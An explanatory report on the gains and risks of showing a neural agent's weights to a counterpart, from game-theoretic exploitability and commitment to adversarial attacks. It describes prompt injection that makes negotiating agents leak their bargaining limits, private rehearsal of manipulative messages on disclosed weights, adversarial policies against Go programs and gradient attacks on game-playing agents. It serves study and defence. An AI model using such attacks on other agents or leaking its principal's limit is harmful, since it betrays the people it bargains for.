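# Showing a neural policy's weights to another agent: exploitation risk and cooperative gain

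## Neural policies, games and the question of disclosure

Software agents now buy, sell and bargain for people and companies, and many of them use a neural network to choose their actions. Such a network consists of a fixed layout of simple calculations and a long list of learned numbers, called its weights. Because the weights are a file, the agent's owner can give the other side a working copy of the agent, which an employer can't do with a human negotiator. Disclosure means giving the weights to the counterpart, the agent on the other side of the interaction.

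Suppose a supplier of machine parts and a manufacturer each have a bargaining agent. A part costs the supplier 60 to make, and the manufacturer would pay up to 100. The supplier's agent offers to reserve capacity all year if the manufacturer stops seeking other suppliers. The manufacturer cannot tell whether the agent would still reserve the capacity if a better-paying customer appeared, so the supplier offers the agent's weights. A well-meaning manufacturer can simulate a few thousand years in which such a customer appears and count how often the agent keeps the reservation. A manufacturer that wants to exploit the supplier can use the same weights to test opening messages privately until one makes the agent reveal its floor of 60 or sell below it, then send that message in the real negotiation.

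Companies already use bargaining agents of this kind. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) cites Walmart, which began using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022. In the trade press, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that set terms and close deals at scale. Agents also bargain with each other. *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office market that the AI company Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees. Copies of its Claude model represented both buyers and sellers and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without a human approving any of them.

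The hostile half of the example is realistic too. Vaccaro and colleagues had 253 participants write instructions for negotiating agents, which then met one another in about 120,000 negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value for its own side planted commands in its messages (prompt injection) that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models as negotiators. Depending on the model, they gave away their principal's limit in 2 to 80% of episodes, and they obeyed an instruction planted in the counterpart's message in 5 to 57% of the episodes that contained one. Using scripted agents, Liu also found that a single sentence revealing the limit cut the surplus the agent had negotiated from 0.70 to zero. In both studies the pressure came only through messages, which a counterpart with the weights could rehearse before sending.

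### What the weights fix and what they leave open

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. In a neural policy, a network with weights w computes these probabilities, written π(a | o; w) for action a after observation o. The network turns the observation into numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one score per action, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. If the only actions are "accept", which scores 2, and "make a counter-offer", which scores 0, the agent accepts with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 88%. In a language model the actions are word fragments, and the agent composes its message one fragment at a time.

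After training, the weights fix this whole function from observations to probabilities, but they don't fix the observations, some of which the agent's owner supplies. A language-model agent reads its owner's instructions, the prompt, before it reads anything from the counterpart. All the agents in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran had the same weights, those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions separated the best from the worst. Instructions mattered much less in Anthropic's market. One employee's agent talked like an exasperated cowboy, as instructed, but sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining earned no statistically significant premium after Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bicycle for $38.

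If the supplier puts its floor price of 60 in the prompt, the weights alone do not reveal it. But a manufacturer that tests the weights under a guessed prompt is then testing a somewhat different agent from the one it will meet, so it has less reason to trust its finding that the agent keeps its word.

The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples from these probabilities. A counterpart with the weights therefore knows the odds of each action but cannot know which one the agent will draw, unless the owner also shares the source of the random numbers.

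Finally, many agents run a search on top of the network, trying out possible continuations before they act. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) studied KataGo, a Go program whose network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player when it simply plays the proposed moves. With the same weights and a search of 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how many continuations it examines), they judge it much stronger than the best humans. Predicting such an agent therefore requires its search settings as well as its weights.

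### A file that anyone can run and nobody can read

A copy of a weights file is exact, and with the same software and input it should compute the same probabilities as the original. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models give varying answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable fragment and chance should play no part. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first makes 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*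 (2025), the largest cause of such reordering is the varying number of requests that a server processes together, and code that computes the same way regardless of that number eliminates this cause. A manufacturer that runs the supplier's file on its own machine can therefore get repeatable results, and they will match the live agent's if the supplier runs the same code.

An agent that receives a file of weights may still be unable to understand it. A clause in a contract covers every situation that fits its description, such as a promise that the seller will reserve capacity if the buyer commits by March. No single weight plays that role, because each one contributes a little to the agent's behaviour in a great many situations. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety* that engineers often cannot understand the systems they design with current training methods, except by reading the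 text a system writes while it reasons. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but leaves every output the same. Two agents that behave identically may therefore have files that look unrelated, and comparing the files will not reveal that the agents behave the same way.

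The remaining option is to run the network and watch what it does. That works for any one situation, but there are too many situations to test them all. A message of 1,000 fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10 to the power of 4,699 forms. Lin and colleagues also point to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property. A network of fixed size that reads inputs of limited length escapes the theorem in principle, since one could try every input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice.

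This is a bigger problem for an honest reader than for a hostile one. The manufacturer can cheat the supplier by finding one message that works, but to rely on the agent's promise it needs to know how the network behaves in every situation that might arise, and a few thousand simulated years cover only a small fraction of them.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory can quantify these gains and losses. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions, a number measuring how good the result is for that player. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action. A mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities, and its payoff is the average over the possible draws. For a single decision on a given observation, a neural policy is a mixed strategy whose probabilities come from the network. A best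 response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. For example, two people each lay down a coin, and one wins a point if the faces match while the other wins it if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, because favoring one face would let the other player profit. Go and two-player poker are also zero-sum. A policy's exploitability in such a game is how much more it loses to a best response than equilibrium play would. An agent's owner has no reason to expect a cooperative reader in a zero-sum game, because any use of the weights that raises the counterpart's payoff lowers the owner's by the same amount.

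In a general-sum game the payoffs need not cancel, so both sides can gain or lose together. In the parts contract, for example, the two companies share 40 per part at any price between 60 and 100, and nothing if talks fail. The price only determines how they split the 40, but whether they reach a deal affects both. In the negotiation competition, agents with warm instructions reached more deals but took less from each, while dominant agents took more from the deals they reached but created less value for the two sides together.

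*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) expects AI systems to meet each other mostly in general-sum games, and offers the example of self-driving cars that each want the other to give way. The standard model of the difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, and only once, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used from here on, the agent's first and the counterpart's second, it looks like this:

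| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier and the manufacturer are in this position if reserving capacity and turning away rivals are both costly and neither can see what the other has done until later. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns the agent 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + 4q. Defecting earns 1 + q more, which is at least one point for any q, so it is the best response to every strategy, including mixed ones. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer 3 each to 1 each.

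### What inspection could change

The argument for defection assumes that neither player's choice can depend on the other's. Open-source game theory drops that assumption. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before acting, so it can cooperate on condition that the other will. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would want to replace its own program while the other's stays the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights, software code and company bylaws among the things that could serve as such programs. The programs in the theorems, however, are short and readable. Those in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) are a few lines of Python, and the simplest, CooperateBot, ignores its input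 and returns "cooperate". *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) lists interpretability and formal verifiability among the advantages of playing through programs, but a file of weights offers neither.

The table also shows that honesty about one's intentions is not enough. If the supplier discloses a policy that always cooperates, a manufacturer that verifies this can safely defect and collect 5, which leaves the supplier with 0. The supplier must instead disclose a conditional cooperator, a policy that cooperates only when it establishes that the counterpart will too. Against such a policy the manufacturer gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation becomes its best response. The supplier's agent must therefore be able to check the manufacturer's agent as well, and the check must be hard to fool, because a manufacturer that finds an input on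 which the check wrongly passes can defect and collect 5.

Compared with mutual defection, the owner gains 2 points if disclosure brings about cooperation and loses 1 if it lets a defector exploit the owner's agent. An owner whose agent would have reached cooperation anyway, through reputation or an enforceable contract, gains nothing from disclosure and could lose 3 points. Owners can also disclose less than the full weights. Duclaux and colleagues use the term "partial transparency" for cases where agents know only some facts about each other, such as that both come from the same company, or can query a model without seeing its weights.

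An agent benefits from letting its counterpart inspect its weights when it gains more from the inspection than it loses to exploitation. Game theory describes both payoffs, but only experiments on real networks can show how often a counterpart with the weights finds a winning input, and how often an honest counterpart can verify anything.

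## What a known policy can lose

A counterpart that knows a policy completely can do no better than play a best response to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this gives an exact measure of the policy's weakness. Every finite game of this kind has a value, v, which is the agent's average payoff when both players play as well as possible. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define a policy's loss as the gap between the value and what the policy earns against a best response:

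loss(π) = v − u(π, b(π))

Here u(π, σ) is the agent's average payoff when it plays policy π and the counterpart plays strategy σ, and b(π) is the counterpart's best response to π. Because v is the most any policy can guarantee, the loss can't be negative, and it is zero only for an optimal policy.

Many games favor one seat, so researchers compute the loss in both seats. Exploitability is the average of the two losses, and a related measure, NashConv, is their sum, so published figures for the same agent can differ by a factor of two. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains a poker agent to adapt to its opponents, halves the NashConv figure from a standard software library to get exploitability per player.

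In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0, so the game's value is 0. Suppose the agent's network plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. A counterpart that always plays paper beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 30% of the time, so it gains 0.1 a round on average. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. Mixing these actions averages their results, so always playing paper is a best response and the policy's exploitability is 0.1. If the network instead plays each action with probability one third, every counterpart strategy averages 0, so the agent loses nothing on average when the counterpart knows its policy.

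These figures assume that the counterpart knows the odds but can't predict the draw. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The agent might take the next number between 0 and 1 and play rock if it is below 0.4, paper if it is between 0.4 and 0.7, and scissors otherwise. A counterpart with the seed can compute the same number and pick the winning action, so it wins a full point every round against both the uniform agent and the lopsided one.

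At temperature zero, anyone with the weights can predict the action, and the network above would always play rock. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that such deterministic policies are maximally exploitable in rock-paper-scissors. An owner that discloses weights should therefore keep sampling actions and draw its random numbers from a source the counterpart can't reproduce.

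### When disclosure cannot hurt

Under some conditions an owner can publish its policy without risking a payoff below the value of the game. The argument rests on the minimax theorem, which covers finite two-player zero-sum games:

max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ) = v

On the left, the agent chooses its policy first and the counterpart replies knowing that policy. On the right, the counterpart chooses first. The theorem states that the order makes no difference when both play optimally. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, recount that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern motivated the two quantities by imagining one player committing before the other.

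An equilibrium policy in such a game earns at least v against every strategy, including those a counterpart could devise only after studying the weights, so studying them cannot push the agent below v. The owner also doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium its agent learned. Lecture slides from Duke University explain that in these games any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

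The same reasoning gives a minimum payoff for a policy that is not at equilibrium. The agent earns at least v − loss(π) on average, whatever the counterpart does. Disclosure doesn't change this minimum, but it makes the counterpart more likely to reduce the agent's payoff to it. A counterpart that only watches the 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 policy will see about 40 rocks in 100 rounds, compared with about 33 from a uniform player. That count typically varies by nearly 5 by chance, so this is weak evidence for switching to paper. A counterpart with the weights can compute the probabilities and play paper from the first round.

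The guarantee of v depends on the game having only two players. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone chooses at random with equal odds, each player averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players agree to show the same face, the third pays 2 half the time, an average loss of 1 per round. The pair can do this without seeing the third player's weights. If they learn from the weights that it shows heads 60% of the time, they can both show tails and raise its average loss to 1.2.

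The condition that the counterpart learns only probabilities matters when players move at the same time or hold hidden information, because randomizing protects them in those games. In a game like Go, where players take turns and both see the whole board, at least one optimal policy never randomizes, and it would lose nothing if the counterpart could predict its next move. The other two conditions are that the policy is an equilibrium policy and that the payoffs are strictly opposed. Trained agents in real dealings usually fail to meet at least one of these two.

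### Why trained networks fall short of equilibrium

In a small game, anyone with the weights can check how far a policy is from equilibrium. *StratFormer* uses Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and 936 information sets, which are groups of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a training method for games with hidden information, describes the procedure. The evaluator runs the network on every information set, records its action probabilities in a table, and then works backward from the end of the game. At each of the counterpart's decisions, it weights the agent's possible hands by how likely the agent was to reach that point with them, and picks the action with the highest average payoff. The resulting strategy is an exact best response to the policy.

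Rudolph and colleagues extended exact calculation to five games with millions of information states, with running times under two minutes on ordinary hardware. The method still has to visit the whole game, which quickly becomes impossible as games get larger. Timbers and colleagues put heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, at about 10¹⁴ decision points and call it barely feasible. The version without betting limits has about 10¹⁶⁰, and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Finding optimal play is also out of reach in games that large, and Wang and colleagues concluded before attacking KataGo that it must have weak spots.

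Training by self-play, where a network improves by playing copies of itself, does not reliably find an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the current network plays rock too often, training shifts it toward paper. The next copy then plays too much paper, which rewards scissors, and the cycle continues. Some idealized forms of self-play do converge, but often only in the average of all the policies produced during training. In fictitious play, for example, each new policy is a best response to the average of its predecessors, and the exploitability of that average shrinks to zero. An owner who discloses weights normally shares one network from the end of training, which may be at any point in the cycle.

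Training also covers only part of a large game. Rudolph and colleagues note that a network meets the same few information states repeatedly in small benchmark games, but in large games it must act in a vast number of states it never visited in training. It can generalize well enough to win ordinary games from such states and still play badly in a few of them, and a best response steers the game toward those few. Using a training method based on game theory does not guarantee protection. In more than 7,000 training runs on the five games, methods built on best responses or on minimizing regret failed to outperform well-tuned general-purpose ones.

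In an extreme example, Timbers and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 games each with a standard learning method that isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In Leduc poker, the trained agent's exploitability was 2.39 points a game, compared with 2.37 for an agent that chose its actions at random. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the figures were 0.79 and 0.78. The training was short and the researchers did not expect a strong agent, so these results show only that learning can leave worst-case play no better than random.

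Guessing an opponent's hidden information can make a policy more exploitable. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write search programs for many games, then measured their exploitability, which the programs had never been selected to reduce. The best programs had an exploitability of 0.91 in Leduc poker and 0.47 in Liar's Dice. These figures rose to 1.21 and 0.57 when the researchers added a component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from its actions. They attribute the increase to deception, since a worst-case opponent can choose its actions to make the guesses wrong.

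Where an exact best response is out of reach, an attacker can train an approximate one. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Whatever the attacker wins is a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues tested how tight this bound is. Against their two trained agents, the learned attackers reached 93% of the exact exploitability in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, their attacker won 99% of the maximum from a random player but only 69% from a player that always calls, while a poker-specific method won 99% from that same player. A failed attack may therefore reflect the choice of attack rather than the strength of the policy. Wang and colleagues add that self-play has usually removed the flaws that are easy to find, so finding the rest may take a long search.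 Such searches have nonetheless succeeded against Go programs and simulated robots.

### Games in which being predictable pays

Outside zero-sum games, a counterpart's best response can help the agent. Conitzer and Sandholm studied this effect in 2006 with a small game, which fits the supplier and the manufacturer. The supplier either reserves capacity for the manufacturer or stays flexible, and the manufacturer places a small or a large order. The supplier's payoff comes first:

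| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier stays flexible** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Supplier reserves capacity** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the supplier does better by staying flexible whatever the manufacturer orders (2 rather than 1 if the order is small, 4 rather than 3 if it is large). The manufacturer expects this and places a small order, so the only equilibrium gives the supplier 2. If the supplier discloses a policy that always reserves capacity, the manufacturer's best response is a large order, and the supplier gets 3 instead of 2.

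The supplier does better still by committing to a mixture in which its policy stays flexible with probability p. The manufacturer then earns p from a small order and 1 − p from a large one, so it places a large order as long as p is below one half. The supplier's payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which approaches 3.5 as p approaches one half. At exactly one half, the manufacturer is indifferent, and the supplier earns 3.5 if the manufacturer still places the large order.

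Weights suit this kind of commitment unusually well because the manufacturer can compute the probability from them directly, provided that it has the inputs the agent will see and that the supplier actually runs the disclosed file. If the supplier only announced a 49% chance of staying flexible, the manufacturer could not check the number by watching one year's decision. The draw must stay secret here too. If the manufacturer could predict the draw, it would place a small order whenever the agent was about to stay flexible, and at p = 0.5 the supplier's average would fall to 2.5.

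A learned policy would need a safety margin, because its probabilities are never exactly what the owner intended. The supplier earns 3.49 at p = 0.49, but at p = 0.51 the manufacturer switches to small orders and the supplier earns 1.51, less than it would have earned without any commitment. An owner that isn't sure of its network's probabilities to within a percentage point would do better to aim for 0.4, which still earns 3.4.

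In general, a player that can commit to any mixed strategy risks little by going first. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove this for two-player games in which one player, the leader, commits and the other replies optimally. The leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its equilibrium payoffs when both move at once. The comparison is between sets because the other player may be indifferent between replies that give the leader different payoffs. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

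This result assumes that the leader chooses its commitment well, which training an agent for equilibrium does not guarantee. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), in a broad class of two-player games, the strategies from an equilibrium where both sides randomize over all their actions are not the best ones to commit to. An owner that plans to disclose its agent would therefore do better to train it against counterparts that respond to the disclosed policy than to train it as if the policy would stay secret and then publish it.

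A leader can also lose by committing only partially. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders that can only commit to a set of actions and choose from it later. Depending on which sets are available, the leader can end up with less than its worst payoff from moving simultaneously. An owner that discloses the weights but withholds the prompt is arguably in this position, since the counterpart learns which policies different prompts could produce but not which one it will face.

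An agent gains nothing from simple commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is always the counterpart's best response, so an agent that commits to cooperating with probability p earns 1 − p. Its best commitment is therefore to always defect, which earns the equilibrium payoff of 1.

In a single encounter, a self-interested counterpart would defect against an agent that always cooperates, whether or not it had seen the agent's weights. Showing the weights causes a loss when the counterpart had been cooperating out of caution. Suppose the two companies play the game every year, with an 80% chance each year that the relationship continues. A manufacturer that expects the supplier to defect forever after one betrayal can earn 3 a year by cooperating, for an expected total of 15. Defecting would earn it 5 once and then 1 a year, for an expected total of 9, so it cooperates. If the manufacturer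 then learns from the weights that the supplier's agent would always cooperate, it can defect every year and collect 25, while the supplier's total drops from 15 to 0. If it had instead learned that the agent would retaliate, it would have had good reason to keep cooperating.

### The cost of disclosure

To compare these cases, an owner needs a measure of what disclosure itself changes. The cost of disclosure is the agent's payoff against a counterpart without access to the weights, minus its payoff against one that has them and a stated computing budget B:

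cost(π, B) = u(π, σ₀) − u(π, σ_B)

Here σ₀ is the strategy the counterpart plays without access, and σ_B is the strategy it finds with the weights and the budget. The cost is negative when disclosure helps. In the capacity game, suppose the supplier's policy is p = 0.49. A manufacturer that expects the equilibrium places a small order, and the supplier earns 1.49. Once the manufacturer has read the weights, it places a large order and the supplier earns 3.49, so the cost is −2.

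The cost can differ sharply from both exploitability and average strength. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, published the figures needed to see this in Kuhn poker, a game with a jack, a queen and a king in which each player antes one chip, gets one card and can bet one more chip. They wrote several flawed players and computed what each loses per hand to an equilibrium player and to a best response, averaged over both seats. If the counterpart plays the equilibrium until it gets the weights, and then has enough computing for an exact best response, the difference is the cost of disclosure:

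| Flawed player | Loses to equilibrium play | Loses to a best response | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| Bets with the jack, never with the king | 0.036 | 0.417 | 0.381 |
| Bets and calls only with the king | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Bets only with the queen | 0.166 | 0.217 | 0.051 |

Because the value of Kuhn poker averages zero over the two seats, the middle column of losses is also each player's exploitability. The player that bets only with the queen does worst against equilibrium play but has the least to lose from disclosure, because an equilibrium opponent already wins most of what an informed one could. The player that bets and calls only with the king breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, so its results against such opponents don't reveal its weakness. A counterpart that knows this policy will fold whenever the player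 bets, because the player must hold the king. When the player passes, the counterpart knows the player doesn't hold the king and can win the pot by bluffing.

Disclosure can also reduce an agent's winnings by more than its exploitability. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors agent from earlier has been winning 0.1 a round against a counterpart that always plays scissors. After disclosure the counterpart switches to paper and the agent loses 0.1 a round, a drop of 0.2 for a policy whose exploitability is only 0.1. Even an equilibrium player can lose winnings this way. In Kuhn poker, it wins 0.144 a hand from an opponent that never bets or calls, but if it gives that opponent its weights, the opponent can play the copy and break even. Disclosure never takes an equilibrium player below the value of the game, but it can remove an advantage over a weaker counterpart.

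The definition includes the counterpart's computing budget because exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns, and both are maximally exploitable. The program that resigns loses nothing from disclosure, because it already loses to everyone. The strong program's loss from disclosure is close to zero against a counterpart with little computing power and becomes large once the budget is enough to find the winning line. In a zero-sum game, a larger budget never hurts a counterpart that uses it well, so the agent's loss from disclosure never falls as the budget grows.

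For a fair comparison, the counterpart without the weights should have the same budget. With enough computing power, that counterpart might train a stronger player from scratch, and the agent's losses would have nothing to do with disclosure. Similarly, Wang and colleagues tracked their adversaries' training and search time so that training KataGo for longer and beating the original would not count as an attack.

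An opponent without access to the weights may also learn the policy by playing against it. Murgoci and colleagues' agent, AlphaExploitem, chooses its actions using the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Against the seven flawed Kuhn players it had trained with, it won about 0.38 chips a hand, where best responses would average 0.41 and equilibrium play 0.08. Against seven players it had not met in training, it won about 0.10, where best responses would average 0.20 and equilibrium play 0.04. Disclosing a familiar player's policy to such an opponent would therefore increase the player's losses by only about 0.03 chips a hand, compared with 0.33 if the opponent had been playing the equilibrium. Kuhn poker makes this kind of learning very easy, however, because it has only 12 information sets, so a player's habits show up within a few dozen hands.

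## What weights give a counterpart beyond watching and querying

A bargaining agent can face far more situations than a Kuhn poker player, and a counterpart that only watches will see it handle few of them. What the agent's weights add depends on what the counterpart could already do without them.

### Levels of access

A counterpart has black-box access when it sees only how the policy acts in their interactions. With gray-box access, it can also run the network on any input it chooses and read the output probabilities. With white-box access, it has the weights, so it can also compute every intermediate value. In the parts negotiation, the manufacturer has black-box access if it knows only the offers it has received. The supplier would grant gray-box access by running a test service that returns the agent's probabilities for any message, and white-box access by sending the weights file.

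Security researchers define these levels of access differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attacker that can query a model "black-box" and one with full knowledge, including the training data, "white-box". An attacker with the parameters but not the training data is "gray-box", and a counterpart with a disclosed weights file would usually fall into this category. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, uses "white-box" for full access to the parameters and "black-box" for attacks that rely on queries alone. An attack that its designers call black-box may therefore need what this report calls gray-box access.

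### What comes with the file

A counterpart with its own copy of the policy can run as many trials as its hardware allows, and the supplier never learns which messages it tried. Without a copy, it has to test messages in real negotiations, where a failed message may spoil the deal and warn the supplier, or on a test service, where the operator can log and cap its queries. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that owners can weaken query-based attacks by limiting the query rate. At ten queries a second, for example, 50 million queries would take 58 days.

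The counterpart can also compute gradients and activations, which the output doesn't show. Gradients measure how much an output would change if one input number changed slightly, and activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Many training methods also teach the network to estimate the payoff it can expect from its current position, and the owner may leave the weights that compute this value estimate in the file. A manufacturer that guesses the agent's prompt could then look for the price at which the agent values a deal no more than a breakdown of talks. That price should be close to the agent's floor.

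If the agent searches before it acts, a counterpart that knows the search settings can run the same search and see the result. This doesn't always require the weights. The attacks on KataGo used only its network's outputs, which is gray-box access.

A counterpart that wants a strong opponent for the agent can also start from a copy of the agent's own network, which is already trained on the game, and train it further against the original. Access to the weights helps honest readers too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists stronger attacks, closer interpretation and further training among the things auditors can do with white-box access but not with queries alone.

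An owner cannot take back a weight file after sharing it. A supplier that catches someone abusing its test service can close the service, but a manufacturer that has the weights can keep them for years or pass them on. The computing budget B in the cost of disclosure therefore has no fixed limit, and it grows as hardware gets cheaper and attack methods improve. The supplier can end the exposure only by replacing the network, and the old file may still help against the new network if the supplier derived it from the old one.

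### How a small change to an input flips an action

Attackers use gradients to build adversarial inputs, which are observations altered or chosen so that a network gives a wrong output. Suppose the supplier's policy takes three numbers as input: how promptly the manufacturer pays, how often it cancels orders, and how much it buys. The policy multiplies them by the weights 1, −2 and 0.5, adds the results and cooperates if the sum is positive. For the input (1, 0.3, 0.2), the sum is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the policy cooperates.

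An attacker that can change each number by at most 0.15 lowers the score most by subtracting 0.15 from the numbers with positive weights and adding 0.15 to those with negative weights. The input becomes (0.85, 0.45, 0.05) and the score 0.85 − 0.9 + 0.025 = −0.025, so the policy defects. A manufacturer that wanted undeserved cooperation would change every number in the opposite direction.

In a linear policy like this one, shifting each input by ε changes the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.15 × 3.5 = 0.525. An attacker that doesn't know the weights has to guess whether to move each input up or down. Only one of the eight combinations flips the action, and the next best lowers the score by just 0.375.

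Guessing becomes much less effective as the number of inputs grows. A network that plays Atari games from four images of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If the network were linear and its weights were all the same size, shifting every input in the right direction would change the score 168 times as much as a typical random pattern of shifts, in which most of the changes cancel out.

A real network isn't linear, but its gradient plays the role of the weights for small changes around a given input. The gradient-sign method computes the change η as

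η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y))

Here x is the observation, w the network's weights and y the policy's action probabilities. J is a loss that is small when the policy is confident in its preferred action. For each input, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which J rises as that input increases. The method uses only the signs of these rates and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises J, which makes the preferred action less likely. If the three-input policy turned its score into probabilities, the formula would give the shifts above.

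An attacker that has the weights can compute the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network. With gray-box access, it can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, which takes 28,225 runs for the Atari network, or by trying random directions, which takes fewer runs but is less accurate. The attack on robots in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses gradients when they are available and otherwise estimates the direction from the robot's predicted actions.

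*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of the method on policies, using agents that three different algorithms had trained on four Atari games. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. This is less than half the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered picture in that format would round the change away. The attacker therefore had to write directly into the network's input. Larger changes to a few pixels did the most damage. In Pong, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one.

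Huang and colleagues also attacked agents without using their weights. They computed the gradient on a surrogate, another network trained for the same game, and applied the resulting change to the target's input. Surrogates trained with the same algorithm from a different random start did less damage than the target's own gradient. Surrogates trained with a different algorithm did the least damage, but they still lowered scores considerably in most games, especially at larger values of ε. When the attacker changed only a few pixels, these surrogates were nearly as effective as the target's own weights for most games and algorithms.

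The gradient-sign method takes a single step, and later methods refine the result over many steps. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, call gradient attacks the greatest threat to neural networks when the attacker can observe the model. These attacks are harder to use on a bargaining agent that reads text, because an attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount.

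### Reading a target's activations during play

Huang and colleagues altered the target's observation directly. In most games a counterpart can only make moves and can't compute a gradient from those moves through the game to its payoff. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested whether a target's internal numbers also help such a counterpart.

They used Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 target agents for 50 million steps each, the first half against a scripted bot and the second half against another trained agent, and then froze them. Next they trained adversaries against the frozen targets, again for 50 million steps. All the adversaries saw the pitch, but they differed in what else they received:

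| Adversary | Extra information about the target | p-value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box control | None | |
| Action and value | Probability of each of its 19 actions, and its value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Latent | Activations of its final layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if the extra information made no difference. All three informed adversaries learned faster than the control and finished ahead of it. The two that saw activations did best, and after 5 million steps they played as well as the control did after 50 million.

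At each step, the adversary feeds the target's activations for the current position into its own network along with the game state. The activations enter at the first and last fully connected layers so that the adversary can learn both complicated and simple uses for them. No one needs to know what any activation means, because training strengthens the connections from those that help the adversary win.

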